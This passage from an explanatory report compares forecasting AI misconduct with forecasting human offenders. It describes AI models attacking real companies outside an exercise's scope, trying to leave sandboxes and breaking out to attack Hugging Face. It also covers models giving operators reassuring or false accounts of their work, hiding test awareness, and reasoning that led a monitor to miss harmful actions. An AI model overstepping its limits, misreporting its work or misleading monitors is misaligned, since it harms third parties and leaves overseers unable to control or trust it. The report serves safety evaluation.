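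A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often and also behaved better, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for its successors came from better training or from better recognition of tests. The same uncertainty makes Opus 5.5's record less reassuring.

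#### How much recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters mainly if it changes how a model behaves, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which compliance with requests differed by more than 1% between the two settings for only five of 25 models, and a 2026 study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal patterns that go with recognising a test changed how models behaved on safety-related tasks.

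These findings are compatible if the effect varies between models and kinds of task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. An average over many models also gives a developer little assurance about the model they are about to release, which may be an exception.

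Some developers look for the problem by comparing how often a model mentions being tested in their tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this check on a model called Beam. Beam mentioned testing about as often in tests as in ordinary use, except on one set of tests that used prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The report adds that a model's silence about testing is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. *EvalDetectBench* supports this caution, citing 2025 work in which models that don't reason before they answer mentioned being tested in under 1% of cases but did not clearly behave as though they were unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it studied, which is separate from what a model says about the prompts.

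#### Tests that look fake

A model that recognizes a simulation may also behave worse than it would in reality, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Unlike evaluation awareness, which makes a model look too safe, this makes it look too dangerous. GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. AISI left Astra out of its main analysis of the July incident for this reason, and Astra's 32% is harder to interpret than Mythos 5's 60%.

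There are still reasons to take Astra's conduct seriously. Souly and colleagues found that it often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and that it sometimes attacked targets it had called probably real. Some of the flaws it reported in the simulation did not exist. For example, it dismissed one string as synthetic because it counted 63 characters instead of the expected 64, but the string did have 64. Its actions also broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not anyone was at risk.

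Models also mistake reality for simulation, as Mythos 5 did in July. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that models raised the idea of a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. Because a model that says "this is only a simulation" can be wrong, a developer who disregards every bad result in which a model says this will miss some behavior that would also occur in reality.

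### What belongs to a model's record

A model's record has an advantage over a person's because every copy of a version runs on the same weights. Researchers can therefore put the model in the same situation hundreds of times, and what one copy does is evidence about the others. Developers can also keep transcripts of everything a model does, but its record of misconduct, like a person's criminal record, includes only what somebody detected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which it found in August, and then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

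A man leaves prison with much the same temperament as when he went in, but a developer may change a model's training, instructions, tools and safeguards between the test and the release. It is therefore difficult to decide which observations count as the record of the system that people will use.

#### Changed instructions and safeguards

Small changes in instructions can have large effects on how a model acts. AISI took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra and added one line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts at the final step fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

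A developer has to know what a model responds to in order to predict which changes will affect its behavior. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. It kept interacting with the company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the business was real hardly changed this (67%), because the model already believed it. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, where the interaction was mostly harmless browsing, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's earlier attacks would therefore be a poor predictor of its conduct after someone had made the limits clear.

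Both organisations also ran their tests without the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity in released products, so their results apply only to the model itself. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have stopped much of what Astra did. Tests without safeguards are still needed to judge what would happen if a safeguard failed.

#### New versions and new situations

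Anthropic ran eight of its models through two kinds of simulated task. The first kind resembled the incidents and gave the model a cybersecurity exercise it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. The second kind was mostly ordinary coding work, but the model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest and also includes AISI's results where they exist.

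| Model | Final harmful step (AISI) | Any severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercise, a forecast of Mythos 5's harmful conduct based on Opus 4.8 would have been far too low, and a forecast of Opus 5's based on Mythos 5 would have been far too high. In AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's models behaved steadily worse over the same period. An earlier version's conduct is some evidence of how its successor will behave, but weaker evidence than the successor's own record would be.

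The same model can also rank differently on different tasks. Mythos 5.1 had the third-highest rate in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercise and the lowest in the sandbox tasks. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between Anthropic's two tests is zero. A comparison of so few models could easily miss a moderate correlation, but these figures are no evidence that models have a general tendency to misbehave across tasks, as human offenders seem to. In the research described in the previous section, behaviour in newly written scenarios also usually predicted little about behaviour in the original tests.

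Even two similar exercises gave very different rates. Opus 5 did serious harm in 31% of Anthropic's runs but took the final step in only 1% of AISI's. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, such as faking an identity, and its automated auditor tried to provoke them. Neither figure estimates how often Opus 5 would do such things in ordinary use, where tasks are rarely impossible.

A single model can make nearly opposite choices in similar decisions, depending on the context. When Anthropic had Opus 5 take over at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time. When Opus 5 took over from a different model in another incident, it almost never declined. Both cases were unusual because Opus 5 was continuing another model's work for a single turn.

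OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI's figures for overstepping are 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol. Both results could be correct. AISI tested models that were stuck on a hard exercise, with safeguards off and a way out apparently open. Astra might overstep less often than Sol in everyday work but more often when it has run out of permitted options. It may also have looked worse only because it more often realised it was in a simulation. A developer forecasting Astra's conduct in a given job should give most weight to the tests that resemble that job.

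### Whether the chain of thought is like leakage

Many models write out their reasoning before and while they act. This chain of thought resembles leakage in people, since it can disclose a plan to someone other than the target. A developer can also read all of it while the model is still working, without having to wait for a friend to report a remark.

A model's reasoning often shows its plan. AISI's researchers could follow Astra's attacks stage by stage in its reasoning. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned possible real-world harm in 40% of the runs in which it attacked, and Astra's did in 99%. Such mentions don't predict an attack, however, because models that held back often mentioned harm too. As with leakage, the important question is whether the model has formed a plan and begun to act on it.

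Astra also disclosed its plans more directly. In the ten scenarios that provoked it most, it asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so it always received the same automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. A person reading those requests would have had a clear warning. As with many mass shooters, the information existed but no one acted on it.

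#### What the reasoning leaves out

The chain of thought can also omit the information a forecaster most needs. In the replays of AISI's incident, between 43% and 89% of the runs in which a model continued attacking contained no mention of harm. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in scheming tests included reasoning about being tested. That is often enough to be a useful warning, but it doesn't show how often the model recognized a test without saying so.

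A model's reasoning can be hard to read even when it contains a warning. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about simulation because Astra reasoned differently from earlier models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that a model can score better on alignment tests while its chain of thought becomes harder to monitor.

#### Reasoning that justifies the plan

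A more serious problem is reasoning that makes a harmful plan look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer in AISI's incident was real, and all 15 pointed towards a simulation. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file in the maintainer's project as a sign that he was an AI agent in 90% of its answers, although the file is just as consistent with a person using an AI coding assistant.

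Anthropic found the same bias in its own Mythos 5 incident. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task. Their evidence is indirect because they had no access to the details of its training. Anthropic reviewed its own training and found no definite cause either.

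The timing of a question therefore affects the answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers. The rate later fell almost to zero, even though the model was closer to doing harm. It was also twice as likely to acknowledge harm when the researchers said its answer was a private note (27% against 13%), which suggests it had been giving its operators a more reassuring account.

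A model's reassurances in its chain of thought can mislead the systems meant to catch misconduct. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor, itself an AI model. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not read the chain of thought, but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning.

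A monitor should take a model's written plan to do harm seriously but give little weight to its written argument that the plan is harmless, for the same reason that a prisoner's admission is more credible than his promise to behave. A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the model's reasoning, and investigate any action that either run flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

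### How developers use this evidence

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, largely because of how the model behaved in tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. In some tests it carried on without asking permission or gave a false account of its actions.

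Those false accounts are more useful to a forecaster than a false promise would be, because a developer can immediately check a model's report of what it did against the log. When a model misreports completed work, developers have reason to distrust its other reports and what it says about future work.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model was also less inclined to give up when a task became hard, an improvement that may be related to the problem. Jain described a trade-off between safety and other goals. AISI's results show why one might exist, because its scenarios started from failed attempts and a model that gave up easily would have done no harm in them.

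Evaluation awareness weakens the case for delaying a release less than it would weaken the case for going ahead. If GPT-6.1 Astra behaved well in some tests because it recognised them, it could behave even worse in use than the results suggest. The results could also make it look more dangerous than it is, if it misbehaved because it knew a simulation wasn't real. OpenAI can accept that risk more easily than a court can accept the risk of detaining a harmless man, because OpenAI's mistake would mainly delay a product.

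Developers also respond to incidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it tightened network controls and monitoring, and restarted its largest run on 28 August under stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. Such measures can limit harm even if nobody can predict which model will misbehave next.

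Anthropic's tests before release had shown milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, which the company described in its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The tests gave no warning of anything as severe as the Mythos 5 incident. None had used an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company has since added such scenarios to its standard tests but expects that other gaps remain.

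#### The weight of a model's own account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) was the company's first account of the incidents and described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. This account relied on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

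Anthropic says in the September assessment that it still trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It now checks them against replays with altered evidence and against the model's internal activity. This is a reasonable use of self-reports, although familiarity with a method doesn't make it accurate.

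In system cards, developers also use models' statements to judge the tests themselves. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, reported that the model's remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A developer can treat such remarks as a reason to discount good results, although the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that their absence does not show that the results can be trusted.
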